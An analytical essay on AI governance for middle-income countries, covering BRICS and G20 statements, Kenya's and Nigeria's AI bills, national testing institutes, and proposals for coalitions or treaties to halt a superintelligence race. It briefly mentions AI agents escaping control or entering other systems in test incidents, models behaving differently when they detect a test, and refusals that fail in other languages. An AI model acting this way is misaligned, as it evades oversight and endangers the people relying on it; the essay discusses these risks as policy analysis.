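On safety, the guidelines state that countries must address "both immediate and long-term risks", in line with national policies and security considerations. Designers should build systems in ways that help detect and prevent misuse such as fraud and computer attacks, and humans should keep "ultimate authority and oversight". The guidelines set no thresholds, tests or deadlines for any of this, and they exclude military uses.

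The leaders' support for open source partly conflicts with the clause on misuse. Open models let researchers in Brazil or Indonesia inspect and adapt systems they could otherwise only rent, and the leaders give outside scrutiny as one reason for supporting them. But developers who release a model openly give up control over its safeguards. The benefits probably outweigh the risks for a weak model. Somebody would have to decide whether to publish a model that could find serious flaws in hospital software, and the leaders don't say who.

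A paragraph near the end is headed "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The leaders call for ethical research and responsible deployment, partly to speed up economic growth. They warn that a few actors might control AGI, which could widen inequality and create new technological dependence. They mention neither extinction nor loss of control. Their warning is very close to Lula's remarks about domination and much milder than his remark about the monster.

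The New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026 is broader than the Rio statement, with 140 points on subjects from UN reform to economic cooperation. The leaders in New Delhi again stressed the central role of the UN and asked for developing countries to have more say in global decisions. They also recognised the risks of AI but, as Mithun MK complained in his commentary on the summit, proposed no restraint on frontier development.

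In the fourteen months between the texts, frontier models became much more capable, and developers disclosed the July incidents with agents under test. The leaders could have asked for outside evaluation or for notice of such incidents, neither of which requires a pause.

### South Africa's turn at the G20

South Africa pursued a similar agenda as G20 chair from December 2024 to November 2025. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, which approached AI mainly as a question of development rather than frontier safety.

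The G20 has one advantage over BRICS, which is that both the United States and China are members. This helped South Africa very little as chair. The Trump administration boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg, and Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the next one, which the United States was to host. Chairing the G20 therefore does not guarantee a middle-income country a meeting with both of the governments it most needs to persuade.

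### Does consensus empty the texts?

BRICS works by consensus, so a commitment goes into a declaration only if China and Russia accept it. A binding limit would constrain China's frontier developers, and China would gain from easier access to chips, which the United States restricts. Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China’s initiative* (2025) links the statement to Chinese diplomacy in its title. On this view, Brazil and South Africa lend credibility to a programme that suits China and get no firm commitment in return.

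The critics can point to two features of the Rio text. It defers to national policies, which lets each government judge its own conduct, and it excludes military uses, on which Russia and China would be especially hard to bind. But it's less clear that Russia and China removed anything from the text. India's officials see no reason to slow their own research, and Lula's forceful speeches have called for rules without proposing a capability threshold or a limit on training. If Brazil and India had written the statement alone, it might have been firmer on oversight, but probably not on frontier models. Similar wording from Beijing and Brasília can also reflect a shared interest, since Brazil had its own reasons to want a UN role and cheaper access.

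Defenders of the UN route can accept that BRICS declarations are weak and still argue that the alternatives leave most countries out. Brazil isn't a member of the G7 and has no seat in talks between the US and China. In New Delhi, Lula listed other forums, including BRICS, the Global Partnership on AI that grew out of the G7, and the organisation China was proposing, and said none could replace the UN's universal role. In the General Assembly, Kenya's vote counts for as much as China's. South Africa's experience at the G20 supports him, since a host can't decide who attends the Assembly the way it can at the G20.

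The General Assembly can recommend rules and create bodies, such as the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but its votes can't force a state to restrain its companies. The Security Council can impose obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them. In the same September speech in which Lula complained that companies were bypassing the UN on AI, he said the organisation's credibility had never been so low and that the veto had given the great powers "the privilege of folly".

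Some people in UN politics want much stronger rules. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, told Agence France-Presse that governments should regulate AI like nuclear arsenals and that Trump and Xi Jinping should cooperate instead of competing. Her proposal again depends on the United States and China agreeing.

The UN route looks more useful if countries enforce its recommendations through national law. If a large majority in the General Assembly recommended that independent evaluators examine frontier models before release, Washington and Beijing could ignore the resolution. But Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa could write the same requirement into their own laws, and a developer would then face one requirement in many markets instead of a different one in each. BRICS leaders have already called for interoperable standards, which fits this approach. The requirement would still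 not cover models that a company uses only internally, and it wouldn't stop anyone from training a more dangerous model.

It also requires somebody to propose a specific rule. The BRICS leaders said in Rio that they would remain open to revising their guidelines, so Brazil could ask them to add a modest rule, such as a duty to notify countries whose systems a developer's agents enter. India would have good reason to agree after the intrusions that CERT-In disclosed in October. If China refused, critics of consensus would have much better evidence for their view than they have now.

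## Kenya, Southeast Asia and the case for testing capacity

A law or UN recommendation that calls for independent evaluation of AI models works only if somebody can carry out the evaluations. Some officials and researchers in Africa and Asia therefore want countries without a frontier developer to start by learning to test the systems they import. They think people and businesses will adopt AI faster if they have good reason to trust it, and so don't expect testing to slow development.

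### Safety as a condition for growth

India's Guidelines put innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, written for the American think tank Brookings, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that this framing is a mistake for emerging economies. They call safety and security "the conditions for sustainable innovation" and say that countries with few resources to absorb shocks have the most to lose without them.

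Part of their case is about avoided losses. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and led to a national emergency. They estimate that it cost 2.4% of annual GDP. If frontier models make such attacks more frequent or more severe, a modest budget for prevention could easily pay for itself. Their figures for Africa are less reliable. They say that cybercrime cost the continent 10% of its GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. The two numbers can't both be right, because Africa's output was about $2.7 trillion, and $4.12 billion is about 0.15% of that.

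They also argue that trust drives adoption, citing M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people store and send money by phone. They credit its success to strong security and the backing of established institutions. But Kenya's central bank let M-PESA launch in 2007, four years before Parliament passed a law on payment systems. M-PESA is therefore a better argument for competent supervision than for early legislation.

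They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a warning of what can happen when a country imports a complex system without enough attention to local conditions, such as a shortage of engineers or environmental hazards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, includes safety standards in its wider programmes of training and infrastructure. An imported AI model can also fail for local reasons that its developer never considered.

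A country that prevents a ransomware attack or a failed project keeps most of the benefit, so its finance ministry has a selfish reason to pay for this kind of safety. That reason is weaker for biological weapons and loss of control, because Kenya would bear the cost of the tests itself but share the benefit with the whole world, as a developer does when it delays a release. Kenya would therefore probably spend too little on these tests unless others helped to pay.

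### Testing for language and testing for danger

Researchers in these countries have mostly studied how models behave in local languages and settings. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

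A small team with ordinary paid access to the model could test for this. It would write a few hundred questions with midwives who speak the language, put them to the model, and ask the midwives to mark the answers. Translating an English test would not be enough. Some harms also don't appear in accuracy scores. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned that a farming tool with a male voice might increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality.

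Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities try to find the most a model can do, either for a determined attacker or when it acts alone. Ordinary access is a poor basis for this, because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked that time, not what the model could do if somebody got past it. Evaluators therefore need a version with weaker safeguards, the tools an attacker would use, and enough time before release for the developer to act on what they find. They also have to isolate the test from the outside world, since an institute with weak containment could cause another incident like those of July 2026.

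Biological misuse is even harder to measure. Evaluators need to estimate human uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with textbooks and a search engine. They give one group the model and another the usual resources, set both a harmless task comparable to the dangerous one, and compare the results. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, evaluators need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Schwab and colleagues found this method in only two of the instruments they mapped, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the British institute's approach to evaluations.

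Existing institutes give a rough idea of the cost. Japan's institute has employed about 23 people, and South Korea planned for at least 30. Singapore's receives S$10 million a year and Australia's has A$29.9 million over four years, so a basic institute costs several million US dollars a year. Malaysia or Indonesia could afford that, and a group of African governments might be able to share the cost. Britain's institute began as a taskforce with £100 million, which would be much harder to match.

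Testing needs far less compute than training. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Evaluators using chips with 80 gigabytes of memory need at least 13 to load the model and more to run long tests quickly, but still far fewer than the 200,000 in Colossus.

For closed models, access is the bigger obstacle. The British institute has no legal power to demand a model and, according to Schwab and colleagues, tests those that companies choose to submit. In April 2024, many companies had still not given outside evaluators early access to their most advanced models. Kenya and Indonesia would depend on the companies' goodwill even more than Britain does.

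### Kenya's place in the networks

Kenya belongs to the main international network of AI safety institutes, an advantage most middle-income countries lack. Governments agreed to form the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute became its coordinator. Its other members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, France and the European Union. India's institute is also meant to take part, but in February 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described Kenya as the only member from the Global South.

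Some of the network's work bears on catastrophic risk. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Kenya's contribution is less clear, since it agreed to join without announcing details of an institute. Membership can give Kenyan officials contacts and methods, but they would still need a laboratory to use the methods, and the network cannot require an American company to hand over a model.

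Thigo thinks even most rich countries have little say over AI. "The global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies," he said in New Delhi. He also wants a broad definition of safety that covers bias, misinformation and environmental harm over a system's whole life. This would bring more of Kenya's everyday concerns into the discussion, but it could also leave little of a small budget for frontier risk.

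He was speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which its organisers also called the Global South AI Safety Research Network. Its founders are research and civil-society organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have a safety institute soon. She thinks independent organisations can fill part of the gap because they work close to the people who use AI and can see risks that laboratory tests miss.

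The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for how well AI works in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, with a study of effects on jobs
- an evaluation of AI tools that give health information to clinicians

None of these projects deals with weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control. That is reasonable for organisations whose strength is local knowledge, but it means the network will not supply the dangerous-capability tests that its members' governments lack. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind India's Guidelines, noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China. He wanted them to coordinate on problems that no country can solve alone.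 With so few specialists available, the networks could easily compete for the same people.

### The Kenyan and Nigerian bills

Evaluators also need somebody to act on their findings. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 would create an AI Commissioner who could inspect systems and premises, demand information from providers and impose fines. Its sponsor, Senator Karen Nyamu, argued that Kenyans "can't be consumers of AI without regulating it", giving false information and lost jobs as examples, according to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*. The Senate's official summary, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026), gives similar reasons for the bill and adds the originality of academic work and children's use of AI, but does not include catastrophic risk among its reasons.

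The Commissioner would sort systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or society. The top tier, "unacceptable risk", is for systems that pose severe threats, and deploying one would be a crime unless regulations allowed an exception. The high-risk tier covers systems used in critical sectors such as healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and security. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to:

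- assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment, and take measures to reduce the risks
- make the system's decisions transparent, traceable and explainable
- keep its datasets and documentation
- make it robust and secure against cyberattacks

Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that they would have to keep these records for at least five years. Providers would also send the Commissioner an annual compliance report, according to Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a law firm's note on what the bill would mean for small businesses. Where AI affects employment, providers would have to assess likely job losses and help retrain workers.

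These rules could apply to a frontier model. A model that helped people build weapons would surely pose a severe threat. Oraro's clause-by-clause commentary, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, also quotes a definition of "provider" that covers people and companies who develop AI. But the bill leaves the detailed criteria for each tier to later regulations. How well the rules covered frontier models would depend on whether the officials who wrote those regulations considered dangerous capabilities and had evaluators who could test for them.

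The penalties would be badly matched to frontier developers. The maximum fine is 5 million Kenyan shillings, a little under $40,000, and individuals could go to prison for up to two years. The fine would be trivial for OpenAI but might force a start-up in Nairobi to close. HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) warns that local developers who build on foreign models such as GPT or Llama may be unable to supply the audit trail the bill demands, because they cannot see how the models were made. A public testing body could ease this burden by examining each widely used model once and publishing results that every local firm could rely on.

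The bill now looks unlikely to pass. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in October that the Senate's technology committee had rejected it because the penalties were too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national policy before legislating. The tracker in Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* shows the bill awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. Even if senators overruled their committee, the National Assembly would also have to consider the bill (Afriwise, *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*).

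Nigeria's digital economy bill of 2025 would also require providers to assess the risks of their systems. Schwab and colleagues report that a regulator would accredit AI auditors, which the Kenyan bill also provides for, and that a minister would publish a yearly evaluation of compliance and of AI's effects on different sectors. Accredited auditors could provide local testing skill. But providers would not have to share their risk assessments with a named authority, and Schwab and colleagues found no prohibitions on general-purpose AI and no duty to report serious incidents. A Nigerian provider could therefore discover a serious danger and not disclose it. Parliament had not enacted the bill by 30 July 2026.

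### Southeast Asia's plans

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has made enforcement central to his case for regional cooperation. He told a panel in New Delhi that standards and regulations have no effect without an agency that can enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The ASEAN AI Safety Network grew out of Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Gobind described a plan in which governments build their own capacity while they coordinate across the region.

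In February 2026 the network was still closer to a plan than a working laboratory. Asked for a priority for the next twelve months, Gobind named building lasting institutions, which he said would need political will, technical skill and money. Digital Watch lists the network's long-term funding among the questions the panel left open. A shared laboratory would make sense for the region because governments could split the cost of specialists and secure computers. But ASEAN's members would have to agree on who could see the results, which may be awkward when a test exposes weaknesses in one member's banks or power grid.

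Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued to the same panel for testing before rule-making. She said small states cannot dictate the rules for AI that comes from elsewhere, but they can turn scientific knowledge into policy. She compared this with aviation, where regulators set the minimum distance between aircraft only after long research, testing and simulation. The comparison works well for a model's reliability in normal use, but less well for frontier risk, because models, unlike aircraft, sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

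At the national level, Vietnam has an AI law, Malaysia plans one and Indonesia has a roadmap. Gobind's point about enforcement applies to all three. For frontier risk, it also matters whether the rules cover the model itself or only its uses, and whether any agency has staff who could examine a model.

Sangbu Kim of the World Bank suggested that poorer countries could gain experience more quickly by joining large technology companies in red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. He argued that AI can strengthen defence as well as attack, provided that countries design security into their systems from the start. Such partnerships would give local engineers practice with strong models, but the company running the exercise would choose which of its models they see.

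### Would small institutes repeat British and American work?

The British institute already tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, tries to break their safeguards and studies how much they help people do harm. A sceptic might ask why Kenya should pay a few engineers to repeat this work with less money and worse access to the models. An attacker can use English wherever he lives, so a model would help him build a weapon about as much in Kenya as in Britain. Companies may also resist a growing number of separate testers. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many developers were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

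The sceptic is mostly right about underlying capabilities. Repeating a biological uplift study in Kenya would be expensive and add little, except as a check on the original. But safeguards can depend on language. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Swahili or Javanese if its developer trained the refusals mainly on English. Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and Masakhane works on about 50 of them. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft acknowledged in New Delhi that companies struggle to extend careful, community-led evaluation across thousands of languages. A small institute with fluent speakers could find a frontier risk in these languages that testers in London or San Francisco had missed, and it would need only ordinary access to the model.

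Middle-income countries also need to test AI agents against their own systems. British evaluators can measure whether an agent can break into a simulated company network, but they have little reason to build a copy of Kenya's mobile-money system or a Malaysian port. Kenyan and Malaysian engineers could build these copies and measure how long their defences hold. Realistic tests would require models with strong cyber capabilities, and developers restrict access to these. Open-weight models are a useful substitute, though tests with them may understate what the best closed models can do.

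Middle-income countries also have a reason not to rely entirely on other governments' results. In 2025 the US Commerce Department told the American institute to represent American interests abroad and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The institute's tests may still be accurate, but a government deciding whether to restrict an American model would want a second opinion. A few specialists who can read a technical evaluation, spot what it left out and repeat its most important parts would be enough to start with.

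Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the New Delhi launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Without a law, the most direct remedy is procurement, which Aneja's network wants to strengthen. A ministry can refuse to buy a model whose safeguards fail in the languages its citizens speak. Kenya could also report such a failure to the developer and to the other members of the international network. This would help people far beyond Kenya and wouldn't have to wait for the Senate.

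## The case for a coalition to restrain the race

Testing an imported model does not stop its developer from training a more dangerous one. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want countries outside the United States and China to act together to slow or limit the race. They argue that these countries would suffer in a catastrophe they had no part in causing, and that neither the United States nor China will stop alone because each expects the other to continue. They also argue that the other countries together hold markets, votes and supplies that the two leaders need, and could use them to demand restraint.

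These countries share a risk of war as well as of loss of control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race would encourage nuclear powers to hand launch decisions to AI. It would also leave each side unsure who was ahead, because AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals. A war between the United States and China would hurt Indonesia or Vietnam whatever their ministers thought of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task).

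The claim that neither the United States nor China will stop alone is weaker. Rendall and colleagues find that talk of a race comes mainly from the United States, and think China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, a coalition would have to persuade Washington before Beijing, and American restraint would be less likely to give China the lead.

### India, Singapore and the first version of the argument

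Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, made an early case that countries such as India and Singapore could influence whether AI causes a global catastrophe, alone or in coalitions. They made four claims:

- Developers may train dangerous models on supercomputers or in rented data centres in these countries.
- Companies improve their models with human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers, and these countries are attractive places to hire such people.
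- Local engineers can fine-tune (retrain) open-weight models until they rival those of the leading companies.
- Poorer countries have shaped international rules before and could do so again.

The claim about training sites is weaker now than when it was made. In 2023 India's best AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India. But Abungu and colleagues already acknowledged that companies seemed to prefer training close to home, and most of the largest clusters are still in the United States. A data centre that only runs finished models gives India little say over how a company trains them. India probably also has less influence than it did through the workers hired to judge models' answers, because developers increasingly use other AI systems in training.

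Fine-tuning gives these countries a responsibility more than a means of pressuring the United States and China. India could require its developers to assess the risks of a powerful fine-tuned model and get approval before releasing one that looked severely dangerous, as Abungu and colleagues propose. That would restrain Indian companies but not American or Chinese ones.

Their record of shaping international rules is more impressive. In 2001 African countries, joined by Brazil, India, Indonesia and others, asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to stop patent rules from blocking access to medicines. The WTO's members confirmed that a government could license cheap copies of a patented drug without the patent owner's consent, and in 2003 they let countries without drug factories import such copies. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India helped secure an agreement that rich countries should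 lead in cutting emissions.

In both cases, though, poorer countries mostly won lighter duties or more freedom. A coalition to restrain the race would try to place new duties on the two strongest states. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer but discouraging precedent. Abungu and colleagues credit the Non-Aligned Movement with making the treaty's review process fairer, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

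They also saw that these countries could use their influence to make things worse. If governments came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their countries' development, they might support weaker international rules and relax their own laws to attract AI developers. India's refusal to pause its own research rests on a similar belief, though it doesn't go that far.

### Starting without the superpowers

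Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens propose a much more confrontational approach, in which middle powers form a coalition by treaty and prevent anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for either superpower to agree. Their work comes from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI.

The argument that time is short rests on an earlier forecast, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. It assumes that AI will come to do most AI research, so whoever has the best system will also improve it fastest and the leader's advantage can only grow. Meanwhile, middle powers would lose diplomatic weight as companies based in the superpowers automated large parts of the middle powers' economies. A middle power could then do little except ally itself with one superpower and hope that its ally would win without a devastating war, keep control of its own AI, and afterwards respect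 the sovereignty of a country it no longer needed.

The claim that the leader's advantage "can only grow" is too strong. A rival might steal the leader's models, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But even an uncertain forecast gives middle powers a reason to act early, while the leaders still need to trade with them.

The coalition's members would begin by controlling exports of AI hardware and software and restricting imports of AI services from countries that stayed outside. If a country pursued more dangerous research, the members would jointly escalate to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. Members would agree on the triggers and responses beforehand so that everyone knew what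 would follow. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see an advantage in joining, since its rival would then face the pressure alone.

The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico together have nearly a third of the world's people but only about a tenth of its output at market exchange rates, so they would need rich partners such as the European Union or Japan. Without India, the group would also fall short on population, with only about 14% of the world's people.

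Other proposals are less demanding. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional in response to dangers such as AI agents that escape their owners' control. For instance, a government could let a company sell its model only after an independent safety test. This needs neither an embargo nor a threat of force, and one country could start it. Its effect would depend on how much revenue a developer would lose by staying out of the market.

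The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits for AI, with robust enforcement. According to the OECD, it launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 50 organisations and over 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and ministers. It calls for a common agreement among all governments, including those of the United States and China, but leaves open whether a coalition should force one.

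In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an article for the magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) also urges the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and work with other countries towards a treaty. He argues that building it still takes an industrial operation big enough to monitor, but that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could change this within a few years. This approach is compatible with a coalition of middle powers, which would matter most if the United States refused.

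### When stopping beats racing

Whether a coalition needs to threaten anyone depends on how much the United States and China themselves fear a catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask when self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

Two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system. A state that pauses is slower and, if it still wins, has no such risk. The payoffs are:

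- **1** for winning safely
- **1 − W** if the rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1
- **−C** for both states if the winner loses control, where C can be far greater than 1

The odds of winning depend on the gap in capability between the two states and on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, a small advantage in capability or speed changes the odds sharply. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), q a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ the boost from racing. If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

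C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × q − 1.

If the rival races, the condition is stricter:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × q − 1.

Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, so that q = 0.5 and W = 1, and set σ at 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. It does better to pause as well only if C is at least 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Against a racing rival, C has to reach about 8.9. With C at 5, in between, the formulas give a state these expected payoffs:

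| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| State pauses | 0.500 | −0.431 |
| State races | 0.082 | −0.325 |

Each state prefers to match the other's choice, whether that is to pause or to race. Both would be much better off if both paused, but neither can safely go first. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", because the outcome depends on whether each side believes the other. Both states race if C is below 1.6, while above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

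If the contest is unequal, and one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the stronger state will pause once C passes about 1.4, even if the other races. The weaker state won't match a pause until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one tries to overtake it.

The model treats C as fixed, but governments act on what they believe about it. Roussel and colleagues think those beliefs are shifting towards a pause. They cite an open letter with over 30,000 signatories, American polls, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the new safety institutes. This is good evidence that experts and the public are concerned, but it is weaker evidence about governments, and Washington now opposes a halt.

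In the model, a "pause" is also more attractive than a ban would be, because one of the two states still gets superintelligence after both pause, with no risk of losing control. A treaty that kept superintelligence from everyone would remove the prize as well as the danger, so the thresholds for it could be quite different.

The model excludes states that aren't racing. Only the two racers make choices or receive payoffs, though a catastrophe would ruin Brazil and Kenya too. Roussel and colleagues leave games with more players to future work, but the extra players they have in mind are other states that could build superintelligence, and they expect these to make pausing harder.

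These numbers can still be used to estimate what a coalition might change by penalizing any state that raced. In the example with C at 5, a penalty of about 0.11 would make pausing the better choice even against a racing rival. That penalty equals about 11% of the value of winning superintelligence safely. If a government believes the prize is world dominance, 11% of it is more than any trade sanction is likely to cost.

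Reassurance could take fewer resources. In the same example, each racer would stop if it were confident that the other had, so countries trusted by both sides might help by supplying inspectors or hosting a monitoring body. They could also press both superpowers for a firm promise that the winner will share the benefits of AI, including with the loser. Such a promise would make a pause easier, because lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

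### A treaty that starts in Washington and Beijing

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, published a draft treaty that takes the opposite approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would have the United States and China lead as the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries would join later, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or under pressure from sanctions. The council could expand to include states with particular leverage over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

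Other countries matter in this plan mainly because they could undo the deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together and nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next contender would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Their treaty therefore has to cover countries that are far from the frontier today.

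The draft's limits would affect middle-income countries quite soon. It prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold California uses to define a frontier model, and requires approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model might exceed the upper limit. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a short piece of text), so a model that used 30 billion of its parameters at a time would exceed the limit after about 5.6 trillion tokens. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to keep them in a monitored facility. This rule would cover many university laboratories and start-ups.

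India would recognise this structure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never joined and which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while asking everyone else to do without. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would at least stop the United States and China from training stronger models too. But the two would still run the system and keep the best existing models, while India would give up projects it hadn't started.

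Countries would find it difficult to stay outside the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It treats a single superintelligence built by a non-member as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so members would deny non-members the means to build one. According to MIRI's *Summary*, states that understood the danger might otherwise resort to military action, and the draft offers them inspections, sanctions and a way to settle disputes.

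MIRI's draft starts with the governments that control most of the chips, so it could restrain frontier AI development as soon as it took effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. Amadori and his co-authors propose one way to create it: a coalition that would push countries into a verification system like MIRI's.

### From shared interest to joint action

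No middle-income government appears to have endorsed the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, MIRI's treaty or a ban on superintelligence. The politicians the OECD reports as supporting the Red Lines call are former office-holders who signed as individuals. Brazil and the BRICS leaders want a central role for the UN but have proposed no limit on training. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria voiced concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI when they signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it didn't commit them to restraining anyone.

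Even governments that accepted every premise might not act. Suppose a successful coalition would spare Kenya $20 billion in expected damage, and joining would cost it $1 billion in lost trade and more expensive AI services. Kenya would get the benefit whether it joined or not, so joining is worth the cost only if it raises the coalition's chance of success by more than five percentage points. Kenya, with about 0.1% of the world's output, can't expect to have that much effect, though India possibly could.

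The 20% thresholds partly solve this problem. No country has to meet its obligations until enough others have signed, and a country that takes the group past the thresholds makes a real difference. Once the agreement is in force, the restrictions on trade with outsiders give latecomers a reason to join. But those restrictions work only if trading with the coalition is worth more than trading with the United States or China, which it probably wouldn't be for the first members.

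Members of smaller groups would find it easier to see who was contributing. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships among middle powers with complementary strengths. She wants these partnerships to increase their members' influence, which they could do without slowing frontier AI development.

Retaliation is a bigger obstacle than free riding. Washington could deal with members one at a time, offering one cheaper chips and threatening another's exports, and each departure would make the next more likely. A member could also make its own deal, trading its cooperation for access to American models. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the Conjecture and ControlAI plan admirably honest about what restraint would take, but doubts that the US government would ever let other countries dictate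 its AI policy.

Rich countries hold most of the coalition's trade leverage. The companies that dominate advanced chipmaking and its machinery are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so export controls by India, Brazil and Kenya would deprive the United States and China of little. Blocking American AI services would immediately hurt Indian software firms, whose clients want them to use the best tools. The plan acknowledges that economic isolation may fail if a superpower believes superintelligence is close, which is when the danger would be greatest.

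The remaining option is force. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, but a training run in Texas falls well outside the usual meaning of "armed attack". Middle-income governments tend to strongly defend the rule against intervention because it protects them from stronger states, and most would surely refuse to weaken it. Threatening to attack data centres in a nuclear-armed state would also create some of the risk of war that the coalition is supposed to reduce.

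Members would also have to agree on what to forbid, which the Red Lines call leaves open. An encyclopaedia entry on it, *Global call for AI red lines*, lists possible prohibitions, including lethal autonomous weapons, the use of AI in nuclear warfare, mass surveillance, social scoring and the impersonation of people. Some would restrict how governments and companies use AI, and others would restrict what a system does, even when someone asks it to. Brazil's AI bill would outlaw autonomous weapons, but BRICS left military uses out of its statement, and a government that watches its own citizens would find it hard to accept a ban on mass surveillance.

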